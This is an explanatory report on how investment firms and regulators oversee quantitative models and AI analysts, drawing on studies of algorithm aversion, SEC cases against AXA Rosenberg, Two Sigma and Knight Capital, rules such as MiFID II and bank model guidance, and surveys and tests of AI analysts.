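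These participants were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, so professional managers may behave differently. Logg (2019) notes that the paper tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although people often cite it as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, researchers who pooled 163 studies propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), finds that consumers' average aversion to AI is only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

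The narrow result is the relevant one for a fund, though, because managers are most tempted to intervene during a drawdown, when they see the model make repeated mistakes. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since losses are evidence that a signal may have stopped working. But the experiments suggest that people lose more confidence in a model than in a person with a worse record.

Letting people change a model's answers a little seems to improve results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people to predict 20 school pupils' percentile ranks on a maths test. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose to rely on it. Among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and they moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. Participants with this option also made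 more accurate forecasts overall, because more of them used the model. In a later experiment in the paper, people who could make only limited adjustments did better over time than people who could adjust without limit. A meta-analysis of 32 experiments, *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), found that attempts to reduce aversion to algorithms have modest success.

The 5 or 10 percent discretion that many quantitative managers allowed in 2007 may have had a similar effect, whether or not the individual decisions were good. But the benefit depends on people being free to abandon the model, so a firm that can require its staff to follow the model has less to gain from letting them adjust it.

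### What fund returns can and cannot show

If human judgement added a great deal, we might expect funds run by people to beat funds run by models. Harvey and colleagues looked for this gap in data on 9,137 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. Most of the funds (6,955) traded mainly stocks, and the other 2,182 were macro funds, which bet on broad movements in markets such as bonds and currencies. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six words or fragments, such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", and as discretionary otherwise. They left out the smallest funds when comparing performance.

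They then removed the part of each group's return that came from well-known sources, such as a rising stock market, leaving what is called alpha. The appraisal ratio divides alpha by the volatility of that remaining return, much as the Sharpe ratio does for the whole return. The figures below are annual and after fees.

| | Systematic macro | Discretionary macro | Systematic equity | Discretionary equity |
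|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above short-term interest rates | 5.01% | 2.86% | 2.88% | 4.09% |
| Alpha | 4.85% | 1.57% | 1.11% | 1.22% |
| Appraisal ratio | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Systematic funds had the higher appraisal ratio in both categories, but the differences in alpha could easily be due to chance. Even the 3.28-point gap between the two kinds of macro fund is not statistically significant by the usual standard. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but they concluded only that the two kinds of fund had performed similarly, so investors had little reason to avoid the systematic ones.

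Miguel and Chen (2021), in *Do machines beat humans?*, reached a less favourable verdict on 270 quantitative mutual funds that bought American stocks between 2000 and 2019. They tested whether successful funds kept doing well. Top performers among both quantitative and human-run funds tended to fall back, but the quantitative ones fell back more than twice as much. Miguel and Chen take this as a sign that machines have less skill. The earlier comparisons they list contradict one another, and some cover only 22 or 32 quantitative funds.

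None of these comparisons measures the effect of overrides. A systematic fund's return already includes the effect of any trades its managers blocked, and many discretionary managers use models. Harvey and colleagues found that the word "quant" was more common in descriptions of discretionary funds than of systematic ones. The two kinds of fund also differ in holdings, fees and borrowing. Testing whether overrides help requires comparing a model's own results with the results after people have changed its decisions.

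A fund can test whether its overrides help by recording what the model would have earned without them. Suppose a manager cancels the $200,000 order for the furniture maker and leaves the money in cash. If the shares then fall 12 percent, the override has saved $24,000, and if they rise 5 percent, it has cost $10,000. Such records build up slowly. If a manager's overrides are right half the time and the threshold is 40 percent, it takes about 100 of them for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Those 100 also have to be independent. Twenty orders cancelled in the same week for the same reason are closer to one observation than to twenty. A firm that overrides its model once or twice a decade will never collect enough cases to learn whether its overrides help.

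The closest public example comes from Formula Investing, a firm run by the investor Joel Greenblatt. Its formula ranked companies by how cheap and how good they were. Clients could have the firm buy the formula's choices automatically or pick from the list themselves. According to Alpha Architect, the automatic accounts returned 84.1 percent between May 2009 and April 2011, while the self-managed accounts returned 59.4 percent and the S&P 500 returned 62.7 percent.

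Both groups started from the same list, so a gap of nearly 25 points is striking. But clients chose which kind of account to have, and those who wanted control may have differed in other ways. Stock prices rose steeply in those two years, so anyone who kept part of an account in cash would have fallen behind even if they chose good stocks. Professionals might also have chosen better than the firm's clients.

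### When accounting rules change

Changes in accounting rules are close to a broken-leg case that affects many companies at once. A model learns from past accounts how a figure such as total assets relates to future returns. If a new rule changes what counts as an asset, the figure can change even though nothing has happened to the business.

The furniture maker's assets fell from, say, $100 million to $92 million when it closed two factories. Suppose it also rents its shops, and a new rule requires it to add $30 million of leases to its balance sheet, which brings its assets to $122 million. The model records growth of 22 percent instead of a fall of 8 percent, and may short a company it should buy. Anyone who has read about the rule can see that the increase came from the change in accounting.

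Dyer, Guest and Yu (2021), in *The Effect of New Accounting Standards on the Performance of Quantitative Investors*, studied three American rule changes of this kind, covering pensions (2006), minority stakes in subsidiaries (2008) and leases (2018). In the year after each change, the performance of quantitative mutual funds relative to discretionary ones fell by an average of 3.3 percent a year. Most of the decline came in the first six months, and it had disappeared by the second year, presumably because the funds had updated their models.

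There were only three events, and one occurred during a financial crisis, so Dyer and colleagues checked whether the losses appeared in funds for which accounting data mattered. The losses were concentrated in value funds, which rely heavily on balance sheets, and were absent among funds that relied on past prices or company size. This makes it less likely that something unrelated caused the quantitative funds' losses.

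Quantitative funds with more human involvement also suffered less. Dyer and colleagues had no direct measure of involvement, so they estimated it roughly from fewer quantitative terms in a fund's regulatory filings and from higher management fees, reasoning that people cost more than computers. Even if these measures are accurate, they do not show what the people did. Someone who removed the leases from every company's total assets would have fixed the problem without forecasting any share price. This form of oversight helps with all 500 companies on a fund's list, whereas blocking the furniture maker's trade helps with only one.

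### Combining analysts and machines

A fund can combine an analyst's forecast with a model's. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested such a combination in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, using nearly a million forecasts by stock analysts of share prices 12 months ahead. Their "AI analyst" predates the use of large language models for this work. It blended older machine-learning methods and used company accounts, the text of company disclosures, and data on industries and the economy.

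Between 2001 and 2018 this system was more accurate than the analyst in 55.9 percent of cases. Part of its advantage came from analysts' predictable biases. After Cao and colleagues used machine learning to correct these, the analysts' forecasts beat the system's about 48 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the system's inputs. The combined version was more accurate than the original in 55.8 percent of cases, so the forecasts evidently contained information that the original system lacked. The combined version also avoided 76 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and 32 percent of the original system's.

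Analysts helped most with companies whose shares rarely traded, companies with many intangible assets, such as brands or patents, and companies at risk of failing. Important facts about such companies may be missing from their accounts, so this result fits the broken-leg argument. But an algorithm set the weight of each forecast based on past results, so the analysts in this study did not overrule anything. Research on expert prediction has found that people are better at collecting information than at combining it, and the analysts here only had to collect it.

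Results with language models are more mixed. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested several models on forecasting earnings from company filings. The best beat the median analyst in only about 40 to 43 percent of cases. When the models started from the analysts' consensus and adjusted it, their forecasts became more like the analysts' but less accurate. This may differ from the earlier study's result because Cao and colleagues fitted the weights for combining forecasts to past data, whereas a language model that starts from a consensus sets the size of the adjustment itself.

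*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports more success from combining a model's forecasts with a market's. The system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, uses language models to search the news and estimate the probability of future events. It matched superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, on a standard set of questions. On a harder set taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, it was less accurate than the market's consensus. But combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone, which can happen when a less accurate forecaster has some information that the market lacks.

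People can also improve an AI system's work by correcting it before the system produces a forecast. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* found that returns and accuracy rose when researchers gave language models a set structure for their analysis and had people repeatedly check the results. The researchers made both changes together, so it is hard to say how much the checking contributed. Some corrections, such as replacing an out-of-date figure, do not require an opinion about the stock.

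## What happens when oversight fails, and what do regulators require?

When Renaissance stopped trading during the flash crash, its staff could see that their price data was late, and they had the authority to act. AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Knight Capital each had a fault that somebody could have confirmed just as directly, without predicting prices. The faults persisted because people hid them, put off fixing them or did not read the warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought cases against all three, and they settled without admitting or denying its findings.

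### AXA Rosenberg: a mistake with units

AXA Rosenberg was a quantitative manager in California whose model chose stocks largely without human involvement. One part of the model forecast returns, another estimated risks, and an optimizer weighed the two to build each client's portfolio.

In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers wrote most of the code connecting it to the optimizer. Some parts of the model used percentages and others decimals, and the programmers did not convert the decimals. As a result, the optimizer gave too little weight to common factor risks, which are risks that many stocks share, such as exposure to one industry.

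Suppose a portfolio full of furniture makers and housebuilders has 10 percent volatility from its industries and 5 percent from events at individual companies. If the two are independent, its total volatility is the square root of 10² + 5², or 11.2 percent. An optimizer that uses 0.10 percent instead of 10 percent for the industry volatility calculates a total of 5.0 percent, so spreading the money across other industries would barely lower the risk it calculates.

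Clients complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries and were performing badly. But this was during the financial crisis, so the firm could plausibly blame the market.

In June 2009 an employee working on the next version of the risk model got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. He presented the error to a small group that included Barr Rosenberg, the firm's chairman and co-founder, who had written the original model. The employee wanted to fix it immediately, but Rosenberg said the correction could wait for the new version, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). He told the group not to tell anyone about the error, including the chief investment officer.

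The chief investment officer's team in London was already testing the model because of the clients' complaints. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the employees who knew about it admitted it existed. On September 24 the investment committee approved the change that fixed the American portfolios, though some members did not know they were correcting a mistake. In October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive found out in late November, when an employee decided to tell him. By then the firm had fixed the other portfolios too.

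The firm told the SEC on March 31, 2010, at the end of the first day of an inspection. It told clients two weeks later, more than nine months after the discovery. An outside consultant put the losses at $217 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry.

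The concealment probably caused only a small part of the loss. The error affected American portfolios for about 29 months, and 26 of those had passed before anyone found it. The SEC did not separate the losses from before and after the discovery, but unless the last few months were unusually bad, clients had already lost most of the money by June 2009.

An independent review of the programmers' code in 2007 would therefore have saved the most. The firm's simulations before launch did not reveal the error. A test with a known answer might have worked better. For example, the firm could have given the optimizer two portfolios that differed only in how much they held in one industry and checked whether its risk estimate rose by the right amount.

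Afterwards, the firm failed to escalate the problem. Its own policy required staff to tell top management about any breakdown in controls that cost more than $25,000. But only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code, and none of that group had compliance duties. The investment committee, which was supposed to approve changes to the model, rarely met. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in remarks quoted by Finextra that quantitative managers often keep their models away from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets.

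### Two Sigma: a weakness that staff had already found

A firm that combines many models wants each new one to add something the others lack. Jian Wu built forecasting models for Two Sigma, a quantitative firm in New York. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

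Copying a model removes diversification, even if the model is good. Suppose a fund splits its money equally between two models with unrelated returns, the same average return and 10 percent volatility each. The fund's volatility is about 7.1 percent, because the models' bad days often fall at different times. If the second model is an undisclosed copy of the first, the fund's volatility rises to 10 percent and its average return stays the same.

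Wu altered his models after Two Sigma had approved them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that he also tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. He received about $23 million in year-end pay. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

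In January 2025, the SEC fined Two Sigma $90 million for failing to fix weaknesses in its controls over models and to supervise Wu. Staff had identified the weaknesses by March 2019, more than two and a half years before Wu's first alleged change, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also objected to exit agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. This requirement could discourage the people most likely to report a neglected weakness.

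The charges against Wu himself are still allegations. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the indictment in September 2025. Caixin Global (2025) reports that he had returned to China in 2023.

Approving a model offers little protection if its author can change it the next day. The simplest remedy is a hard limit in the software that blocks any model whose settings differ from the approved copy and requires a second person to approve any change. Two Sigma could also have compared its models' live forecasts with one another, since the forecasts of copied models would have become unusually similar. That comparison is easier to evade, because someone who knew about it could make each copy slightly different.

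### Knight Capital: 97 unread emails

The software that failed at Knight Capital, a broker, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It made no forecasts, but funds' orders pass through similar software, so a fund with a sound investment model can still end up with disastrous trades.

If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Knight's software might send ten orders for 100 shares each. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares bought and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that after this change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

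In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Over 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones, and lost more than $460 million.

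Senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display the limit, sound an alarm or stop any orders, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The technology staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. A procedure for acting on the emails could also have prevented it. An automatic limit on the firm's total positions would have been the most useful of the three safeguards, because it would have contained the damage even if everyone had missed the original mistake. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it left test data in a live system. Knight fixed that system without asking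 whether others could also send bad orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Rules for trading systems

The market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to American markets to screen orders before they reach the market. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. The limits must cover each customer as well as the broker itself. Brokers must also review the controls regularly.

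A fund that trades through a broker is therefore subject to the limits the broker sets under this rule. Suppose the fund that bought the furniture maker's stock has $10 million of capital, and its broker caps its orders at $30 million a day. If a misplaced decimal point causes the fund's model to order $100 million of stock, the broker's software should reject the excess, but it would not block a year of bad trades within the limit.

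The fund manager's duties are broader and less specific. American investment advisers must act in their clients' interests, and those registered with the SEC must have written policies designed to prevent violations of the law. In the AXA Rosenberg case, the SEC treated the coding of the model as a risk that those policies had to cover. The manager had told clients that its model controlled common factor risks, so it needed reasonable procedures to ensure that it did.

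European Union rules cover the trading system in more detail. Under the MiFID II directive and technical standards from 2017, firms that use algorithmic trading must test their algorithms before use and release them with cautious limits on measures such as order values and positions. They must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of the triggering event. Firms must also employ enough people who understand the algorithms, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

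Knight's staff lacked most of this help. A kill function would have been particularly useful, because they spent the 45 minutes trying to repair the software while it was still trading. But a kill function only cancels unfilled orders, so Knight would still have held whatever it had already bought or shorted.

The European rules on algorithmic trading have two important gaps for investment models. First, the rules apply only when a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A model that produces a monthly list of trades for a person to place by hand can fall outside them. Second, managers of collective funds are generally exempt from MiFID II, although its algorithmic trading rules cover managers that are direct members of an exchange. Other EU laws require fund managers to have their own risk management.

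### Bank guidance and the gap for AI

American banks have long had separate guidance on models. The 2011 version, known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", or critical review by informed people who were independent enough to be objective. AXA Rosenberg was not a bank, but it could have benefited from this kind of review in 2007.

Three bank regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new version covers testing, validation, monitoring and clear responsibility for models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

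It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank's regression on asset growth falls within the guidance, while an AI analyst that reads annual reports and recommends trades does not. This seems backwards, since the AI analyst is harder to test. A bank is still expected to supervise such a system. Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote in which regulators tell banks to use their own risk management practices to decide on controls for tools that the guidance omits.

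The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules, so a bank could comply with it fully and still miss a fault like Knight's. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI before deciding what to do next. That request was still a plan in June 2026, when The Financial Express reported that regulators were looking more closely at how banks use AI.

Securities regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in June 2025. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, reminded them in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 warned about AI agents acting without human validation. It suggested, as good practice, that firms consider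 where to keep a person involved, but it did not require a person to approve each trade.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on a system that makes named senior managers personally accountable for areas of a firm's business. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions went a little further in 2021, with a non-binding recommendation that a suitably senior person sign off on the first use of an AI system and on substantial updates.

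The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, but ordinary investment models are not among them. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. Even for high-risk systems, the general duty is to ensure that people can understand, monitor and stop them. The act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of biometric identification.

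### Approval and accountability

None of these rules requires a person to approve every investment decision. The table shows where they require a person's approval and where they only require someone to be responsible.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What a person must approve | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers with market access | The controls, which the chief executive certifies each year | The broker and its chief executive |
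| US investment adviser rules | Advisers registered with the SEC | No particular model or trade | The adviser, which must appoint a chief compliance officer |
| US bank model guidance | Nobody, since it is not enforceable | Nothing | Each bank assigns responsibility |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms and some direct exchange members | New algorithms, substantial updates and exceptions to order limits | The firm's senior management |
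| UK senior managers regime | Most regulated financial firms | No particular model or trade | A named senior manager |

An executive can certify a firm's controls without an adequate review of them. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012, five months before the accident. The document mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he did not notice. The SEC found a more serious problem in the reviews behind the certification, in which the firm had never considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

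Under the European approach, if a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorize it. Human approval is more likely to be useful here because these exceptions should be rare enough for the person to examine each one, whereas nobody could have examined all 4 million of Knight's trades.

Approval of substantial updates is harder to apply to an AI analyst than to a regression, where a new signal or a change in coefficients is easy to identify. An AI analyst might start recommending different trades because its supplier has replaced the underlying language model, or because an employee has reworded its instructions. A firm that lets either change go live without review has the same weakness as Two Sigma, whose models could change after approval.

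## How much do AI analysts already decide, and how well do they do?

Most asset managers now use AI in research, but very few let it decide what to buy. The investment consultant Mercer surveyed 131 managers worldwide in February 2026. According to its report, *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), 55 percent had integrated AI into at least one investment process and another 27 percent were running pilots. Only 5 percent gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

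Five percent of the 131 firms surveyed is six or seven firms. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, an article on the same survey, puts the share at 6 percent. Even the lower figure may overstate how many firms let AI trade alone, since the category also includes semi-autonomous systems and systems that only make recommendations.

The answers also depend on what each firm calls AI. Fabozzi and colleagues found that many firms already let models run nearly all of their stock portfolios in 2007. A firm that has followed a regression for twenty years has delegated far more than most of Mercer's respondents, but may not consider the regression AI.

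Some firms had expected to move faster. In a 2024 Mercer survey of 150 managers, 21 percent planned to launch AI-driven strategies within a year, according to Finextra's *Asset managers embracing AI but need to go further*. Some of those plans may have slipped, or "AI-driven" may have meant that AI would supply forecasts while people still chose the trades.

Figures from other surveys range from 2 to 95 percent because the surveys cover different things. The table draws on AllMind's *AI in Asset Management* (2026), a compilation by a company that sells AI research software.

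| Who answered | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 150 fund managers, 2025 | Any use of generative AI at work | 95% |
| 35 of the largest asset managers, 2026 | Firm-wide access to a general tool such as ChatGPT | 77% |
| 131 asset managers, 2026 (Mercer's survey) | AI in at least one investment process | 55% |
| 180 smaller managers, 2026 | AI in every business function | 42% |
| 118 British financial firms, 2024 | Uses of AI that were fully autonomous | 2% |

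The fund-rating company Morningstar applied a stricter test, looking across about 3,200 strategies for AI as a core part of the investment process. Its report *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* found this at fewer than 20 firms, most of them established quantitative managers such as AQR and BlackRock. Yet nearly all of the 300 or so firms that Morningstar reviews claim to use AI in some form. They have a marketing reason to say so, and no regulator has defined what counts as using AI.

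Legal documents suggest much less use. A European regulator found in 2025 that about 145 of 44,000 European retail funds, or one in 300, disclosed in their prospectuses and filings that they used AI. That count is probably too low because of the same lack of a definition.

Morningstar found that managers who pick stocks by hand commonly use a general-purpose chatbot for a first pass at the research and make the investment decisions themselves. Ninety One, an asset manager, is taking a more experimental approach by developing agents that shadow its human analysts, so it can learn where each does better. A firm that records both sets of recommendations can compare them before it gives the agents any authority.

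### How four firms divide the work

At Man Group, the AI system described earlier does the research and people approve the results. Gary Collier, the firm's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in July 2026 how the system's agents divide the work (transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). Some agents search academic papers and labelled datasets for an economic hypothesis worth testing. Others code and backtest the idea, and another set evaluates the results.

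An agent must name its hypothesis and explain it in plain English before any agent writes code. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at the firm, told AI Street that the agent must then stick to that hypothesis. If an agent predicts that fast-growing companies will do badly but the backtest finds that they did well, neither the agent nor a human researcher may flip the signal and recommend buying them. Developers read the code line by line before it goes live. Monitoring tools then compare the signal's live results with its backtest and with how fast the firm expected it to fade.

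Collier put the number of models approved by a human investment committee at 15 or 20. A year earlier, Fang had spoken of several dozen approved signals, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*. One model can combine several signals, which may explain the difference. Either count would be more informative with the number of proposals the committee rejected. The committee would be doing most of the choosing itself if it approved 20 of 500 proposals, but relying heavily on the agents' own filtering if it approved 20 of 25.

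Bridgewater, the hedge fund behind the forecasting system described earlier, has delegated more. In 2024 it launched a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning. Greg Jensen, its co-chief investment officer, told Fortune (2024) that the leap was "using machine intelligence to generate the alpha". Bridgewater's *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* tells investors that AI generates the fund's investment logic. It adds that the firm will use AI directly for investment decisions once the firm has determined that this use, and how it is overseen, are consistent with its obligations to the fund.

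By that account, people decide whether to trust the system, and the system works out what to buy and why. The system may not be a language model, since Bridgewater's definition of AI tools also covers older kinds of machine learning. The fund had $3.3 billion of gross assets in March 2026, according to a copy of regulatory data on HedgeFundsList's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*. Gross assets can include borrowed money, so investors have not necessarily added $1.3 billion since the launch.

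About 95 percent of Balyasny Asset Management's roughly 180 investment teams use its AI research platform, according to *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), a case study by OpenAI, which supplies some of the models. The case study reports that one agent cut the analysis of central bank speeches from two days to about 30 minutes, and it describes the output as informing human decisions.

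A system can have a lot of influence without any formal authority. One of Balyasny's agents, for example, continuously updates the probability that announced takeovers will go through. Suppose a rival offers $50 a share for the furniture maker, whose shares trade at $48 and would fall to $35 if the deal collapsed. Buying gains $2 a share if the deal closes and loses $13 if it fails, so it is profitable on average only if the chance of closing is above 13/15, or about 87 percent. Buying would make sense if the agent estimated 90 percent, but not if it estimated 80 percent. The manager makes the decision, but the agent's estimate determines it unless the manager has an independent one.

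The High Conviction US Equity AI-Managed ETF (HIAI), an exchange-traded fund whose shares trade like a stock, officially has no such division. It launched in the summer of 2026, and Tal Schwartz, chief executive of the company behind it, said that its AI does not help a portfolio manager make decisions but "makes them" (quoted in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*). Every week its system picks 40 to 60 of the 1,000 most heavily traded American stocks, sets the size of each position and moves toward cash when it detects more risk.

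According to Webull's launch note, *AI Does the Stock-Picking in this New ETF*, HIAI's system applies Bayesian probability and portfolio optimization to more than 30 years of market history. The note doesn't mention a language model. On this description, HIAI is a small quantitative fund with bold marketing, and its system does the same job as the forecasting engine and optimizer that quantitative managers were already using in 2007. Two other funds with "AI-Managed" in their names still list human portfolio managers. FINQ's *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026) added one of those managers in March.

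Firms also disagree about where in the research AI belongs. Citadel encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from having it form investment theses on its own. Even so, some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research, as Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October 2026. Challenging a thesis may be hard to separate from forming one, because a system that judges nine out of ten ideas to be weak has in effect chosen the tenth.

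### What returns show so far

Few firms say that AI has raised their returns. In Mercer's survey, 69 percent reported greater operational efficiency and 55 percent reported faster or better insights, but only 8 percent (10 or 11 firms) reported a measurable improvement in returns. If all of these were among the roughly 72 firms that had integrated AI, about one in seven of the firms using it this way reported better returns. Eight percent of respondents reported lower volatility, possibly including some of the same firms.

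This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A firm can measure the time AI saves on a report within a week, but it can't credit AI with a higher return without years of results and a record of what it would have bought otherwise. The firms that did report a gain face the same difficulty, and the survey didn't include a common method for measuring gains.

Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* states that the firm's AI systems manage billions of dollars and are generating alpha, but it gives no return, period or benchmark. HIAI publishes its results, as every ETF does, but the fund is too new and too small for them to mean much. It held $510,000 on August 25, 2026, according to Pensions & Investments' *HIAI* (2026), so its 0.87 percent fee would bring in about $4,400 a year.

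It is hard to measure AI's effect on returns by comparing funds that use it with funds that don't. Morningstar found that the serious users are mostly large quantitative firms with good data and long experience, which could also explain any better returns.

Simulations avoid that problem, but they can overstate what an AI analyst would earn today. In work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers tested an AI analyst against human fund managers over a simulated 30 years. The AI in such a test competes against investors who had nothing like it at the time. A fund that uses the same methods today trades against other funds that also use them, so it should expect to earn less.

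Many reports on simulated trading agents also leave out basic information. Xia and colleagues examined 80 systems in detail and found that trading costs were reported for only 47, and the treatment of companies that had since failed or left the market for only 48. Trading costs can determine whether an agent beats the market. Suppose an agent replaces half of its portfolio every week and pays 0.1 percent of the value of each purchase and sale. It trades the equivalent of its whole portfolio weekly, so it pays about 5.2 percent of the portfolio's value a year. A strategy that beats the market by 5 percentage points a year before costs would lose to it after costs.

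### What a few weeks of live trading can show

In contests such as Alpha Arena and LiveTradeBench, language models trade at live prices. This removes look-ahead bias, since no model can have read about prices that do not exist yet. However, returns are noisy and the tests are short.

A simple formula gives the size of the problem. If a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of S and the test lasts T years, then the number of standard errors by which its average return should exceed the risk-free rate is:

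S × √T

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about two, which here is the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years tested. An AI analyst with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good for a stock fund, would have a t-statistic of 0.39 after eight weeks. It would need four years to reach two, and an analyst with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need sixteen.

Suppose this analyst's portfolio has a volatility of 20 percent a year. Over eight weeks it should beat Treasury bills by about 3 percent on average, but the typical swing in either direction is nearly 8 percent. It will lag Treasury bills about 35 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an analyst with no skill, so lagging them in an eight-week contest is only weak evidence that an analyst lacks skill.

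Two methods make a short test more informative. Comparing each model with a portfolio that holds equal amounts of the same stocks removes much of the market's movement, which has nothing to do with skill. Running each model several times also helps, because results can vary widely between runs. In the Bitcoin experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they varied so much that a contest with a single run could have ranked some models almost anywhere. Extraordinary skill would show up quickly even in a short test, since a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 4 reaches two standard errors in three months.

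Waiting for a longer record doesn't fully solve the problem for an AI analyst. A fund can run the same regression for sixteen years, but a language model will probably be out of date within one or two, and its replacement may trade differently. The fund then has to judge how much weight to give the old model's record when assessing the new one, and it can't determine that from the returns alone.

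A few weeks are enough for a fund to see whether an agent sends valid orders, whether it uses today's figures instead of last quarter's, and whether it trades so often that trading costs use up its profits. An agent that makes 50 decisions a day makes 2,000 in eight weeks, so these errors are much easier to measure than skill at picking stocks.

### Testing the analyst's work directly

In two 2026 tests, AI analysts were useful but made too many mistakes for anyone to accept their work unchecked. AllMind cites the Vals Finance Agent v2 test, which has 927 questions like those analysts answer. In August 2026, the best model scored 61 percent with partial credit and 51 percent when an answer had to meet every requirement. In an April test from JPMorganChase, 100 professional reports on 25 large American companies averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale, while the best AI agent's reports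 averaged 2.31. Newer models may well do better on both tests.

Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) tested models on a more basic part of the job, deciding what is worth reading. Its six tasks include judging whether a news article matters to an investor in the broad economy. General models scored only about 50 percent when given a plain statement of each task. Detailed instructions from the firm's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2 percent. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80 percent before relying on such a system every day.

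The firm then trained an open model on human-labelled examples, which raised its accuracy to 84.7 percent at less than a tenth of the cost per task. Non-experts produced the first set of labels and made many errors. Relabelling everything would have taken experts too long, so they reviewed only the examples on which the model and the labellers disagreed. If an analyst receives 200 articles a day, the trained model would misjudge about 31 and the best general model about 44.

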